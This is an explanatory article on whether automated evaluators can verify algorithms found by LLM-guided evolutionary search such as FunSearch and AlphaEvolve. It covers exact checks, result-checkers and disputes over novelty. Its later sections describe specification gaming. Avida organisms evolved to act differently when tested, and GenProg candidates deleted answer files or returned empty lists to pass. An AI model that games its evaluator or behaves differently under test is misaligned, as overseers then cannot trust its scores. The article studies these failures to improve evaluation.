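# Can automated evaluators verify algorithms found by LLM-guided evolutionary search?

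## How a language model evolves programs and what the evaluator checks

In LLM-guided evolutionary search, a large language model (LLM), the kind of AI behind chatbots and coding assistants, rewrites an existing computer program. Separate code, called the evaluator, runs the new version and scores it. The search keeps the programs that score best and returns them to the model for another rewrite. After hundreds or thousands of rounds, the best program can be far better than the one a person started with. Mathematicians use the method to look for record-breaking geometric and combinatorial objects, and companies use it to speed up software and improve forecasts.

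*AgenticEvolve* (Peng, Lan and colleagues, 2026) describes genetic programming, an older method, as mutating and recombining code with no knowledge of what the code computes. A language model makes better-informed changes because it was trained on a great deal of code and can try a technique that suits the problem. But the search selects programs by their scores, so neither the model nor a person has to be right about why a change helps. This leaves open when a good score is a good reason to trust a program that no human understands.

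### The loop

The user supplies an evaluator and a seed program, which can be crude as long as it runs. The user marks the blocks of the seed program that the model may change, and the rest stays fixed. The evaluator runs a candidate (one program proposed during the search) and returns one or more numbers. Older work calls the evaluator the fitness function, and mathematicians often call it the verifier. The search then repeats the following steps.

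1. It picks one or more parents from its store of earlier programs, mostly ones with high scores.
2. It puts the parents' code and scores into a prompt, often with a description of the problem and advice from the user.
3. The language model returns a change. This may be a small search-and-replace edit or a complete new program, and in some systems the model also merges two programs into one.
4. The evaluator runs the resulting candidate, usually under a time limit.
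5. It computes a score from what the candidate produced. Candidates that crash, run out of time or return an invalid answer earn no place among the parents.
6. Successful candidates go into the store with their scores.

*OpenEvolve* (2025), the announcement of an open-source system of this kind, describes one run from start to finish. The task was to place 26 circles in a square with sides of length 1, without overlaps, so that the sum of their radii was as large as possible. The seed program put one circle in the middle with two rings around it, for a sum of about 1.87. By generation 10 the search had found a hexagonal layout with a sum of 2.18, and by generation 100 a grid with a sum of 2.32. For a second phase, the author changed the prompt to suggest optimization techniques. The final program passes the positions and radii to a standard numerical optimizer instead of relying on a hand-set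 pattern, and reaches a sum of 2.634.

A setting controls how strongly the search favors high-scoring programs. *ShinkaEvolve* (Lange, Imajuku and Cetin, 2025) describes a rule that ranks the stored programs from best (rank 1) to worst and picks the program of rank *r* with probability proportional to *r*^(−α). With α = 0, every program has the same chance. With α = 1 and three programs, the chances are 55%, 27% and 18%. As α grows, the search approaches hill-climbing, in which only the current best program has offspring.

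A search that builds only on the best program so far tends to get stuck, so most systems keep a variety of programs. They split the stored programs into "islands", populations that evolve separately and occasionally exchange programs. Many also use MAP-Elites, which sorts programs into cells by features such as length and keeps the best program in each cell.

None of these steps checks whether the score is correct. If a candidate scores well because of a mistake in the evaluator, it becomes a parent, its code appears in later prompts as an example to improve on, and copies of it can spread to other islands. A scoring error can therefore redirect the whole search, rather than spoil one result as it would in an ordinary experiment.

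### FunSearch and AlphaEvolve

Today's systems descend from FunSearch, which a team at the AI company Google DeepMind built. Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues (2023), in *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models*, paired an evaluator with Codey, a fast code-writing model, and drew about a million samples from it. Each prompt held two earlier versions of a function, sorted by score and labelled v0 and v1, and the model wrote the next one. The same company followed in May 2025 with AlphaEvolve, which Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaEvolve*, compare with its predecessor along these lines:

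| | FunSearch | AlphaEvolve |
|---|---|---|
| Code that evolves | one Python function, up to 10–20 lines | a whole file, up to hundreds of lines, in any language |
| Time for one evaluation | up to 20 minutes on one processor | hours, in parallel, on specialised chips |
| Scores | one | several at once |
| Samples from the language model | millions | thousands |

The differences in the first three rows change what the evaluator has to do. FunSearch evolved a small function inside a fixed skeleton, which could rule out many errors by construction. In its best-known run, a search for large sets of vectors that contain no forbidden triple, the evolved function only ranked the vectors. Fixed code then went down the ranking and added a vector only if it formed no forbidden triple with those already chosen. Even a nonsensical ranking would have produced a valid set, though a small one. AlphaEvolve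 can rewrite far more of a program. In the run that found a way to multiply 4 × 4 complex matrices with 48 multiplications, it changed the program's optimizer and its loss function, the quantity the program tries to minimize. The evaluator therefore has to catch errors that a fixed skeleton would have made impossible.

Longer evaluations widen the range of tasks, since a candidate can train a neural network or run a long simulation before it is scored, but they also make each test use more compute. Novikov and colleagues consider it feasible to use around 100 compute-hours on a single candidate. To save compute, they use a cascade, a series of increasingly difficult tests in which only promising candidates advance. The first stage may check very little. *Discovering KV Cache Eviction Policies via LLM-Guided Program Evolution (2026)* describes a search for rules about which parts of a language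 model's working memory to discard, and its first stage checks only that the code parses and that its imports are valid. Even a candidate that passes every stage has run only under as many conditions as the compute budget allowed.

Multiple scores let a user ask for both speed and accuracy, but someone has to choose what to measure and how to weigh it. The retailer Coolblue wanted a demand forecast that worked well over both the first 7 days and the full 28. Its evaluator combined the two periods and added a strict penalty for forecasts that were too low (Nawalgaria and Tamulevičius, 2026, *Solve harder problems with AlphaEvolve, now available to everyone on Google Cloud*). AlphaEvolve also accepts scores from another language model for qualities that are hard to write down as code, such as simplicity, but that model can make mistakes.

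Outside Google, researchers mostly use open versions. OpenEvolve copies AlphaEvolve's design. ShinkaEvolve, from the Japanese company Sakana AI, is designed to need fewer samples, and it found a better circle packing than AlphaEvolve's after about 150. In the newer AgenticEvolve, the language model works as an agent that writes and runs its own experiments before it submits a candidate. Peng and colleagues hid the inputs of their formal evaluation from the agent in two of their tasks. They also withheld anything a candidate printed while the evaluator ran it, because a program could otherwise print statistics of the hidden data for the agent to read. They did not confine the candidates in an operating-system sandbox.

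### Search mode and generalizer mode

In *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano, Tao and colleagues (2025) tried AlphaEvolve on 67 mathematical problems, using it in two modes.

In search mode, the evolved program is itself a search procedure. The evaluator runs it for a fixed time, say 100 seconds, and scores it by the best object it finds. Calling a language model takes far more computation than testing one graph or one arrangement of points, so it is more efficient to have each call produce a procedure that can then test millions of objects. Each new procedure starts from the best object so far and has to improve on it. Early in a run, the best-scoring procedures tend to make large, rough improvements, and later ones make small refinements. The final record may therefore come from a chain of programs, none of which could have found it from scratch. The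 mathematicians concede that the programs are hard to interpret, but this matters little to them because they want the object, which they can still study by any method.

In generalizer mode, the result is a program that must build a good object for every size *n*, and the evaluator runs it on a range of sizes. Georgiev and colleagues got programs that generalized better when they showed AlphaEvolve earlier solutions only for small sizes.

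One of their problems concerns Kakeya sets. Take a three-dimensional grid of points whose coordinates are whole numbers modulo a prime *p*. A Kakeya set contains a line in every direction, and the aim is to make it as small as possible. The evaluator ran each candidate on many large primes and averaged the sizes of the sets, scaled so that different primes were comparable. One construction that came out of this has at most

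*p*³/4 + 7*p*²/8 − 1/8

points, for every prime *p* that leaves remainder 1 when divided by 4. For *p* = 5 that is 53 of the 125 points in the grid. "Every prime" is more than the score could show, though, since the evaluator had tried only finitely many. The team gave the construction to Deep Think, another of Google's AI systems, which derived a proof and an exact formula for the size. A further system, AlphaProof, turned this into a formal proof, one written so that a computer can check every step, in the language Lean. In four dimensions the argument was too hard for AlphaProof, and the mathematicians checked it by hand.

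### What a score can support

People may interpret a score as any of three different claims: that an object has a certain property, that a program did well on certain inputs, or that a program will do well on all inputs or in the physical world.

FunSearch's best-known result is a cap set of 512 vectors in eight dimensions, found by Romera-Paredes and colleagues. The largest previously known had 496. A cap set is a set of vectors with entries 0, 1 and 2 in which no three different vectors add up to zero modulo 3. For any two different vectors, exactly one third vector brings the sum to zero, so a computer can go through all 130,816 pairs in the set and confirm that the third vector is never in it. This is an exact check, meaning that it settles the whole claim. Anyone who doubts the result can write a new checker in a few lines without reading the program that built the set.

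This check shows that a cap set of size 512 exists, but not whether a larger one does (mathematicians know the true maximum only up to six dimensions). *RadonBench (2026)*, a recent benchmark in combinatorial geometry, uses the same approach to check evolved programs that construct sets of points. Its evaluator, which the search cannot edit, recomputes the relevant geometric properties of every set it receives.

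Bin packing is an example of the claim about certain inputs. Items of various sizes arrive one at a time, and a program must put each into a bin immediately, using as few bins as it can. A common rule, best fit, puts each item in the fullest bin that can hold it. Romera-Paredes and colleagues evolved a better rule on a set of generated examples and then ran it on four standard collections. On the collection with the most items, it used 2.47% more bins than a theoretical minimum, compared with 4.94% for best fit. This is a sampled test, which covers only some of the possible inputs or conditions. The run on the standard collections was also a held-out test, one whose inputs and results the search never uses. A computer can count bins without error, so the figures for those inputs are as reliable as the cap set result.

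An evaluator's score leaves open whether an improvement will persist under conditions not used for scoring. *Beyond the Hype (2025)* reports that there were five training examples and that the item sizes in all four collections come from the same distribution, so good results there don't show how the packing rule performs on other kinds of items. *An In-depth Study of LLM Contributions to the Bin Packing Problem (2025)* cites benchmarking in which many evolved packing rules generalized poorly beyond narrow groups of inputs. Similarly, an evaluator can score Coolblue's forecast on past sales, but the company needs it to be right about next month's sales.

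For software, a formal proof can sometimes replace sampling. If someone can write a specification, a precise statement of what the program must do, a proof may show that the program meets it on every input. No such specification exists for how next month's customers will behave.

These claims are easy to confuse because the search reports all of them as an increase in a single number. In *EPOCH*, Guo, Mo and colleagues (2026) argue that researchers too readily conflate benchmark gains, finite certificates such as the list of 512 vectors, and general theorems. In their system, each task fixes in advance which claims its checks may support. A check can pass, fail or remain unresolved, and the system admits a result only on a pass. They state that passing a finite test supports only what the test covered.

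A score can mislead because a candidate transfers poorly or because it is an exploit, meaning that it scores well through a fault in the evaluator without doing the intended task. A packing rule that works on one distribution of sizes and fails on another is not an exploit, because it did pack the items it was tested on. Suppose, though, that a problem calls for a function that is positive everywhere, and the evaluator tests it at a thousand points. A candidate could get a record score by returning a function that dips below zero between those points. Georgiev and colleagues encountered loopholes of this type in their experiments. Such an evaluator looks like an exact check, perhaps even to the person who wrote it, but it is a sampled test because it checks only a thousand points.

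### Four views

There are four main views on when a score justifies trust. The first is that checking the result is enough, so nobody needs to understand the program behind an answer if there are what Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025) describes as "automated evaluators that verify answers". The second is that a strong search finds the evaluator's faults, so a surprisingly high score is also a reason to suspect the evaluator. The third is that trust requires knowing how the program works, since people can't otherwise predict what it will do in untested cases. The fourth is the hope that a formal proof can replace both testing and understanding. *Finding faster quantum algorithms with agents and formal verification* (Shirobokov, Jaderberg and Babbush, 2026) applies this approach to the design of quantum algorithms.

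## The view that checking the result is enough

Some answers are hard to find but easy to check. A sudoku can take an hour to solve, but checking a completed grid takes a minute, and the check is the same whether the solver reasoned, guessed or copied. People who think checking the result is enough apply the same reasoning to evolved programs.

The AI researcher Jason Wei, in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, describes AlphaEvolve as "a very clever instantiation of guess-and-check". Wei expects AI to solve every task that is solvable and easy to verify. The best tasks for this have an agreed standard of success and a check that takes seconds, can run on many answers at once, tracks quality closely and ranks answers from worse to better. Novikov and colleagues write that automatic evaluation lets AlphaEvolve "avoid any incorrect suggestions from the base LLM". Romera-Paredes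 and colleagues gave the same reason for FunSearch's design, which uses a separate program to filter out the plausible falsehoods that language models produce.

The philosopher Eamon Duede defends a version of this view in *Deep Learning Opacity in Scientific Discovery* (2023). Philosophers of science have long distinguished the context of discovery, in which someone comes up with an idea, from the context of justification, in which scientists establish whether it is true. Duede argues that scientists often use opaque neural networks only for discovery. Mathematicians may use a network to decide where to look for a theorem, for instance, and then prove the theorem by ordinary means. The proof does not depend on the network, so they can trust the theorem without explaining how the network works.

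Checking the result is a familiar practice in mathematics. Courses on differential equations teach methods without justifying them, but Cook (2024) points out in *Asymmetric generation / verification costs* that the solutions can be justified even if the methods can't. Suppose someone guesses that *y* = *e*^(2*x*) solves *y*′ = 2*y*. The derivative of *e*^(2*x*) is 2*e*^(2*x*), which is 2*y*, so the guess is right.

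Failed attempts don't weaken an exact check either. If a search tries ten thousand packing rules on the same few examples, the winner's score may be partly due to luck with those examples. A set of vectors that meets every condition in the definition of a cap set is a cap set, however many attempts failed before it. Wei makes a similar point about overfitting, or fitting a solution too closely to the problems used to develop it. This is normally a fault, but someone with one valuable unsolved problem only needs the solution to work on that problem.

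### Checking a way to multiply matrices

Matrix multiplication combines two square tables of numbers, A and B, into a third. For 2 × 2 matrices, the entry in the top right corner of the product is *a*₁₁*b*₁₂ + *a*₁₂*b*₂₂, and the other three entries have the same form. The obvious method therefore takes eight multiplications. In 1969 Volker Strassen found a method that takes seven. Dumas, Pernet and Sedoglavic (2025), in *A non-commutative algorithm for multiplying 4×4 matrices using 48 non-complex multiplications*, list the seven products:

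- *p*₁ = *a*₁₁(*b*₁₂ − *b*₂₂)
- *p*₂ = (*a*₁₁ + *a*₁₂)*b*₂₂
- *p*₃ = (*a*₂₁ + *a*₂₂)*b*₁₁
- *p*₄ = (*a*₁₂ − *a*₂₂)(*b*₂₁ + *b*₂₂)
- *p*₅ = (*a*₁₁ + *a*₂₂)(*b*₁₁ + *b*₂₂)
- *p*₆ = *a*₂₂(*b*₂₁ − *b*₁₁)
- *p*₇ = (*a*₂₁ − *a*₁₁)(*b*₁₁ + *b*₁₂)

Few people could guess where these come from, but anyone who knows school algebra can check them. The method gives the top right entry as *p*₁ + *p*₂. Multiplying out the brackets gives

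*a*₁₁*b*₁₂ − *a*₁₁*b*₂₂ + *a*₁₁*b*₂₂ + *a*₁₂*b*₂₂ = *a*₁₁*b*₁₂ + *a*₁₂*b*₂₂,

which is the required entry. The top left entry is *p*₅ + *p*₄ − *p*₂ + *p*₆, the bottom left is *p*₃ + *p*₆, and the bottom right is *p*₅ + *p*₇ + *p*₁ − *p*₃. Each of them reduces to the right expression in the same way. The algebra holds for all numbers at once, so there is no need to try the method on examples.

Strassen's formulas always keep an *a* to the left of a *b*, so they still hold when the entries are themselves matrices, for which the order of multiplication matters. A 4 × 4 matrix is a 2 × 2 arrangement of 2 × 2 blocks, so applying the method twice multiplies two 4 × 4 matrices with 7 × 7 = 49 multiplications. AlphaEvolve reduced this to 48.

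A computer checks the new scheme as it would check Strassen's, by comparing coefficients. There is one equation for each choice of an entry of A, an entry of B and an entry of the product matrix. In the scheme's formula for the third entry, the coefficients of the product of the first two must add up to 1 if that product belongs there, and to 0 if it doesn't. In Strassen's scheme, for example, *a*₁₁*b*₂₂ does not belong in the top right entry, and its coefficients, −1 in *p*₁ and +1 in *p*₂, add up to 0. A 4 × 4 matrix has 16 entries, so there are 16 × 16 × 16 = 4,096 equations. The sum must be 1 in 64 of them and 0 in the other 4,032. The scheme itself is a list of 2,304 coefficients, and an ordinary computer can check all the equations in well under a second.

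Finding those coefficients is far harder. According to Quanta Magazine's *AI Reveals New Possibilities in Matrix Multiplication*, each step of the search can offer more than 10¹² options, even in fairly simple cases. The program that AlphaEvolve evolved to find them is also strange. It adds random noise to its own partial solutions and to the target they are meant to match. It also replaces some values at random, in a step labeled "hallucination" in its code, and varies one of its limits in a repeating cycle. Some of these techniques may have done nothing, but we can know that the 48 products are correct without finding out which ones helped.

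The arithmetic does have to be exact, because an optimizer can bring the error in the 4,096 equations very close to zero without ever reaching a scheme that satisfies them. Novikov and colleagues therefore had the evaluator round every coefficient to the nearest integer or half-integer before checking the scheme. The research group Epoch AI lists the search for a scheme with 47 multiplications among its open problems. Epoch AI's *The Rank of the 4×4 Matrix-Multiplication Tensor* rules out decimals in submissions for the same reason, so an entrant has to write 1/2 instead of 0.5.

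People outside Google could repeat the check within days. In *About That 4x4 Matrix Multiplication Result*, John May posted worksheets for the algebra program Maple that build the formulas, count the operations and confirm that the results are right. Others could also build on the scheme without understanding where it came from. Some of AlphaEvolve's coefficients are complex numbers, which involve the square root of −1, but Dumas and colleagues found a change of coordinates that leaves only ordinary fractions and still uses 48 multiplications. They used some of the scheme's symmetries, though they remark that the origins of such symmetries remain unclear.

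The gap between searching and checking is even larger for FunSearch's cap set. There are 3⁸ = 6,561 vectors in eight dimensions, and more than 10⁷⁰⁰ ways to choose 512 of them. Checking one choice takes only the 130,816 steps described earlier.

### Checking each answer a program gives

A cap set or a multiplication scheme needs to be checked only once. But a program that people keep using produces new answers on new inputs, and one correct answer doesn't guarantee that the next will be correct. An older approach from computer science is to check every answer as the program produces it.

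Manuel Blum and Sampath Kannan developed the idea in *Designing Programs That Check Their Work*, first presented in 1989. Their checker takes a program, an input and the program's answer. It accepts if the program is correct on all inputs, and very probably reports a fault if this particular answer is wrong. It doesn't have to establish that the program works in general, and it may treat the program as a black box.

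The checker can also use the untrusted program to test the program's own answers. Suppose a program decides whether two networks, G and H, are the same apart from the names of their points. If it answers yes, the checker can request a matching of the points and check the links. If it answers no, there is no matching to check, so the checker tosses a coin to choose G or H, shuffles the names of the chosen network's points and runs the program to compare the shuffled network with G. If G and H are different, a correct program will answer yes when the coin chose G and no when it chose H. But if they are the same, the shuffled network contains no information about which one was chosen, so each round exposes the false answer with a probability of at least 1/2.

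A certifying algorithm makes checking easier by giving evidence, called a certificate, along with its answer. For example, a certifying program asked for the largest number that divides both 252 and 198 answers 18 and adds that 4 × 252 − 5 × 198 = 18. The user checks that 18 divides both numbers and that the equation holds. Any number that divides both 252 and 198 must also divide 4 × 252 − 5 × 198, which is 18, so it can't be larger than 18. The user can therefore verify the answer with two divisions and one line of arithmetic, without knowing how the program found it.

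Some checks save work but carry a small, known risk of error. In 1977 Rūsiņš Freivalds published a test for whether a matrix C is the product of A and B. Recomputing the product of two *n* × *n* matrices in the ordinary way takes *n*³ multiplications. Freivalds' test picks a random vector *r* of 0s and 1s, multiplies B by *r* and then A by the result, and compares this with C times *r*. That takes about 3*n*² multiplications, which for *n* = 1,000 is less than 1/300 as many.

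For example, let A have rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and let B have rows (5, 6) and (7, 8). The correct product has rows (19, 22) and (43, 50). Suppose a program returns a matrix C with 51 in place of 50. With *r* = (0, 1), multiplying *r* by B and then by A gives (22, 50), but multiplying *r* by C gives (22, 51), so the test detects the error. It also detects the error with *r* = (1, 1). With (1, 0) or (0, 0), the wrong entry is multiplied by zero and the test misses it.

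Each round has at most a 1/2 chance of missing an error, however many entries are wrong. Let D be the difference between the true product and C, and suppose D has a nonzero entry in row *i* and column *j*. The possible vectors form pairs that differ only in position *j*. Within each pair, the two results for row *i* differ by the nonzero entry, so at most one of them can be zero. At least half of all vectors therefore reveal the error. With a fresh random vector each time, the chance of missing it in all of *k* rounds is at most 2⁻ᵏ, which is less than one in a million after 20 rounds.

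Freivalds' test uses random samples, but it is much stronger than running a program on a sample of inputs because its bound holds for every possible wrong answer, including one designed to pass. The bound requires that the program can't predict the random vectors. If an evolved program could read them in advance, it could return a wrong matrix whose errors those vectors would not detect.

Checks of this kind let people use a program they neither understand nor fully trust, as long as they have another method for when its answers fail. For example, operators of electricity grids have to set the output of power stations to meet demand while staying within physical limits. Google trained a neural network to propose settings, and a computer can test each proposal against the limits. Novikov and colleagues report that AlphaEvolve raised the share of proposals that met the limits from 14% to over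 88%, which reduced the need for computationally intensive further processing.

Many useful claims are hard to check, however. A computer can easily confirm that a packing program has put every item in a bin and overfilled none, but confirming that no other packing uses fewer bins may be as hard as solving the problem from scratch. Similarly, in matrix multiplication, a list of coefficients proves that 48 multiplications are enough, but nobody has a comparable proof that 47 are too few. Wei also gives examples in which checking is harder than proposing. Anyone can invent a diet of bison and broccoli in a moment, but it would take years to learn whether it is good for people.

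One of Wei's examples of easy checking is less convincing. Wei writes that any layperson can quickly verify whether a website like Instagram works properly, although building one takes engineers years. A layperson can confirm that the pages load and the buttons respond, but this sampled test would not reveal a leak of private messages or a failure under heavy traffic.

### Measurement in use

Companies that adopt evolved programs usually have no check comparable to the 4,096 equations, but they can still measure whether a program does its job. Google's use of AlphaEvolve is the best-known example.

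Google's data centers constantly assign computing jobs to machines. A machine that has run out of memory may still have idle processors, which no waiting job can use. AlphaEvolve evolved a short rule that scores how well a job suits each machine. Novikov and colleagues scored the candidates in a simulator that replayed past workloads, then tested the chosen rule on recent workloads that the search had not used. It did better than the rule already in service, so Google introduced it across its data centers. Measurements after that agreed with the simulator, and the rule recovers an average of 0.7% of the company's computing capacity.

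This is good evidence for the claim that matters to Google, because the company measured the gain on the machines where it wanted it. A scheduling rule is also fairly safe to trust on such evidence, since a bad decision wastes some capacity and engineers who notice the waste can go back to the old rule. But the case only partly supports the idea that understanding is unnecessary. Google had also considered deep reinforcement learning, which would have used a neural network to make the decisions. Novikov and colleagues write that they preferred the evolved rule because it performed better and engineers could read it, debug it and predict what it would do.

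Mistakes in computer chips are harder to correct because a circuit can't be changed after manufacture. In 2025, AlphaEvolve proposed a change to an arithmetic circuit in Google's TPUs, its AI chips. The change removed unnecessary bits and was meant to preserve the circuit's function. Google required any such proposal to be verified as preserving that function, and the chip's designers confirmed that this one was correct. The software that turns circuit descriptions into hardware had independently found the same simplification.

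In May 2026, Novikov and colleagues quoted Google's chief scientist, Jeff Dean, on a circuit design "so counterintuitive yet efficient" that the company built it into its next generation of TPUs. This is weaker support for the view that checking is enough than it sounds, because the announcement doesn't describe the circuit, the tests it passed or who ran them. "Counterintuitive" may also mean only that the design surprised the engineers, who could have understood it well by the time they approved it.

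Outsiders can't repeat any of these measurements the way they can repeat the algebra. The computer scientist Ernest Davis (2025) found Google's gains impressive, but he explains in *Some comments on AlphaEvolve* that the company had published too little for him to evaluate them in depth. Anyone who accepts the 0.7% figure is trusting that Google's staff measured it properly.

### Correct results that may not be new or useful

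Checking the 4,096 equations shows that AlphaEvolve's scheme works, but it can't show whether the scheme was new. People began to dispute its novelty almost at once. Novikov and colleagues described it as the first improvement on Strassen's method for 4 × 4 complex matrices in 56 years. John May replied that Shmuel Winograd had published a method in 1968 that needs only 48 multiplications, and that Abraham Waksman had reduced the number to 46 in 1970. The blog post *Matrix multiplication update* had mentioned Winograd's method in 2022, before the dispute began.

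Winograd's method relies on the identity

(*a*₁ + *b*₂)(*a*₂ + *b*₁) = *a*₁*a*₂ + *a*₁*b*₁ + *b*₂*a*₂ + *b*₂*b*₁.

This one multiplication gives both middle terms, which are the ones used in the matrix product. The outer terms involve only *a*'s or only *b*'s, so the method can compute them once for each row of A and each column of B, and subtract them wherever they occur. This takes 8 multiplications for the rows, 8 for the columns and 32 for the entries, or 48 in total. But the matrix product contains *a*₂*b*₂, while the identity gives *b*₂*a*₂. These are equal for ordinary numbers but usually not for blocks of a larger matrix, so Winograd's method, unlike Strassen's, cannot be applied repeatedly to blocks.

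Both sides were therefore partly right. For multiplying two 4 × 4 matrices of ordinary numbers with as few multiplications as possible, AlphaEvolve's 48 was worse than a result from 1970. It was an advance among schemes that also work on blocks, and Novikov and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that methods with fewer than 49 multiplications existed outside that group. Even within the group, it may not have been first. *A more accurate rational non-commutative algorithm for multiplying 4×4 matrices* (Dumas, Pernet and Sedoglavic, 2026) points to a similar result that Igor Kaporin published in November 2024, six months before AlphaEvolve's, though Epoch AI credits AlphaEvolve. An evaluator doesn't establish whether a result is new, because that requires a search of the literature and agreement about what counts as the same problem.

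The scheme's usefulness is also doubtful. When it is applied repeatedly to large *n* × *n* matrices, the number of multiplications grows as *n*^2.7925, compared with *n*^2.8074 for Strassen's method. But by John May's count, it takes 1,264 additions before any simplification, compared with 318 for two rounds of Strassen's method. May notes that Maple generally uses neither, because the ordinary method makes better use of a computer's memory and is usually faster. Davis also objected that multiplying two real matrices with a scheme that uses complex numbers could take anywhere from 50 to 144 real multiplications. Dumas and colleagues removed this problem later the same month by publishing a version that uses ordinary fractions.

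Another weakness is that the equations don't measure rounding error. Computers usually store numbers to a limited number of digits, so small rounding errors build up during a calculation. Two schemes can satisfy all 4,096 equations exactly and still differ in how fast these errors grow. In their 2026 paper, Dumas and colleagues transformed their earlier scheme into a more accurate one that also satisfies the equations. By one standard measure, the bound on its error grows as *n*^2.335 instead of *n*^2.628.

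The record for 4 × 4 schemes that work on blocks is still 48 multiplications, and Epoch AI lists 47 as unsolved. An earlier Google DeepMind system, AlphaTensor, did reach 47, but only for arithmetic in which 1 + 1 = 0. For very large matrices, theorists already had methods with an exponent of about 2.37 when AlphaEvolve appeared, though these are impractical. In the fall of 2026 OpenAI lowered the exponent to 9/4, or 2.25, with a method that Shpilka (2026) sets out explicitly in *Exposition of OpenAI’s Matrix Multiplication in Exponent 9/4 (and an explicit algorithm)*. In November the company argued in a preprint that no method can have a lower exponent. Maier (2026) reports in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* that a computer has checked only part of that proof. AlphaEvolve's scheme is still correct, but it now looks like a much smaller step than it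 did in 2025.

How much a correct result adds to mathematics is also a matter of judgment. AlphaEvolve found a way for 593 spheres in eleven dimensions to touch a central sphere of the same size without overlapping, one more than the previous record. Davis doubted that this was as interesting as earlier work that reached 592, some of which came from a general study of geometric symmetry. Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* counts 23 small improvements on the best known results and 36 ties among the 67 problems that Georgiev and colleagues tried.

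The same article describes a case in which the score did not reflect the main discovery. Jordan Ellenberg, Geordie Williamson and three other mathematicians were looking for large values of a quantity related to ways of shuffling a deck of cards. AlphaEvolve produced about 50 lines of code that scored well. When the mathematicians tried to work out what the code was doing, Ellenberg noticed that it shrank to about five lines if the number of cards was a power of 2. From the short version, they saw that it built high-dimensional cubes, which nobody had expected. The evaluator had measured the quantity they asked for, but they learned about the cubes only by reading the program.

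## The view that search finds the faults in its test

Most evaluators measure a stand-in for what their users want. Someone who wants working software counts the tests it passes, and someone who wants a robot to walk measures how far it travels. These stand-ins are usually good enough for judging human work, because a programmer who writes code to pass the tests is also trying to make it work. A search keeps whatever raises the score, so a record score may come from a fault in the evaluator rather than a better algorithm.

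People who have run evolutionary searches make this case most strongly. In 2020, Lehman, Clune and colleagues published 32 first-hand stories about evolution inside computers in *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution*. They argue that experimenters overestimate how well a simple number measures the quality they want, and that exploiting a loophole in the measure is often easier than achieving the intended result. Victoria Krakovna, a researcher at Google DeepMind, keeps a broader list, *Specification gaming examples in AI*, which covers any solution that "literally satisfies the stated objective" without solving the problem the designer had in mind.

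### Organisms that stopped when tested

Charles Ofria, a computer scientist at Michigan State University, works with Avida, a system in which short programs copy themselves, mutate and compete. Avida gives these digital organisms numbers. If an organism performs certain operations on the numbers, such as checking whether two are equal, Avida runs its code faster, so it makes more copies of itself.

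Ofria was studying how organisms cope with high mutation rates. To separate this from the advantage of performing the operations, Ofria tried to stop replication from getting faster. After each mutation, the system paused and measured the mutant's replication rate in a separate test environment. It deleted any mutant that replicated faster than its parent and kept the rest. Replication rates held steady for a while, then unexpectedly began to rise.

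This happened because the test environment always supplied the same numbers. Organisms had evolved that stopped replicating when they received those numbers but replicated quickly on others. They could evolve this way without understanding that they were being tested, because the system deleted every mutant whose improvement showed up in the test and only undetected improvements could spread.

Ofria first tried drawing the test numbers at random, from the same distribution as in the main environment. This helped, but replication rates kept rising because organisms evolved that performed the rewarded operations only some of the time. An organism that performs an operation half the time has a 50% chance of passing one test. Repeating the test would not have caught every such organism, since one that performs the operation one time in ten would pass ten tests in a row about 35% of the time.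 Ofria finally solved the problem by tracking replication rates along each line of descent and removing, in real time, any organism that would have outpaced its ancestors, which seems to have left no separate test to pass.

Accounts differ on what the organisms did during the test. Zimmer (2005) reported in *Discover* magazine that they stopped processing numbers, and quoted Ofria's summary of their behavior, "Let's play dead". Lehman and colleagues, who include Ofria, write that the organisms stopped replicating. Ellefsen and Clune (2015) write in *The surprising creativity of digital evolution* that the organisms gave wrong answers. All three accounts agree that the organisms behaved differently on the test's questions and so escaped deletion.

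Some retellings also connect the story to a well-known paper in *Nature*, *Evolution of digital organisms at high mutation rates leads to survival of the flattest* (2001), by Wilke, Wang and colleagues, including Ofria. The blogger Muehlhauser, citing an account by Ofria, places the story within the research that led to the paper, and Lehman and colleagues cite the paper as the context of the work. But the paper reports a different experiment. Wilke and colleagues evolved 40 pairs of populations, with a mutation rate four times higher in one population of each pair. They then let organisms from 12 of the pairs compete, and found that slower but more robust organisms won when mutation rates were high enough. The evidence that organisms evolved to evade a test comes from Ofria's own recollection, which was in print by 2005, and not from this experiment.

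### Creatures that scored without jumping

Peter Krcah wanted simulated creatures made of blocks to jump as high as possible, and scored each one by the greatest height its center of gravity reached. This produced creatures about 15 cm tall that jumped about 7 cm. Occasionally, though, it produced a tall tower that never moved, because a tower's center of gravity is already high.

To fix this, Krcah changed the score to the greatest distance between the ground and the block that had started out lowest. A motionless tower now scored nothing. Some of the new creatures were extremely tall, and their scores were almost ten times better. But when Krcah watched them move, they were falling over rather than jumping. Each had a few large blocks at the top of a long, thin pole. It kicked the foot of the pole off the ground and fell head first, which swung the foot high into the air and earned the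 high score.

Karl Sims encountered a similar problem in the 1990s while trying to evolve creatures that could walk. He scored them on their average speed over the ground during ten simulated seconds, and the creatures that evolved were tall and rigid and fell over. Some also somersaulted to travel farther. Sims prevented this by letting each creature settle before he measured its speed, so that it could no longer score by falling from its starting position.

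### The empty list

GenProg repairs faulty programs by evolving changes to their code and scoring each version by the number of tests it passes. When MIT Lincoln Laboratory tried it on a faulty sorting program, the tests checked whether the numbers in the output were in order. GenProg produced a version that always returned an empty list, which passed because it contained no numbers that were out of order.

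A sorting program's output must be in order, and it must contain exactly the numbers that were in the input. The tests had left out the second requirement, perhaps because a human programmer would be unlikely to break it so completely. Adding it would be easy, and the two requirements together allow an exact check of any output.

Other GenProg experiments failed in different ways. In one, the evaluator compared each program's output with correct answers stored in files. One candidate deleted the files, and the evaluator then gave perfect scores to that candidate and to other programs in the population, which were still broken. In another experiment, researchers limited the processor time programs could use, and GenProg produced programs that slept forever, which uses no processor time. Lehman and colleagues report that changing the score or banning certain behaviors eventually led to properly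 repaired programs in all these cases.

### Carbon atoms in one place

The evaluators in these stories were fairly simple, but expert tools can have similar faults. William Punch and physicists looked for low-energy arrangements of carbon atoms, hoping to find something like a buckyball, a hollow cage of carbon. The score came from the physicists' own model of the forces between atoms. They had tested the model thoroughly, but the search still found a fault in it by placing all the atoms at the same point in space.

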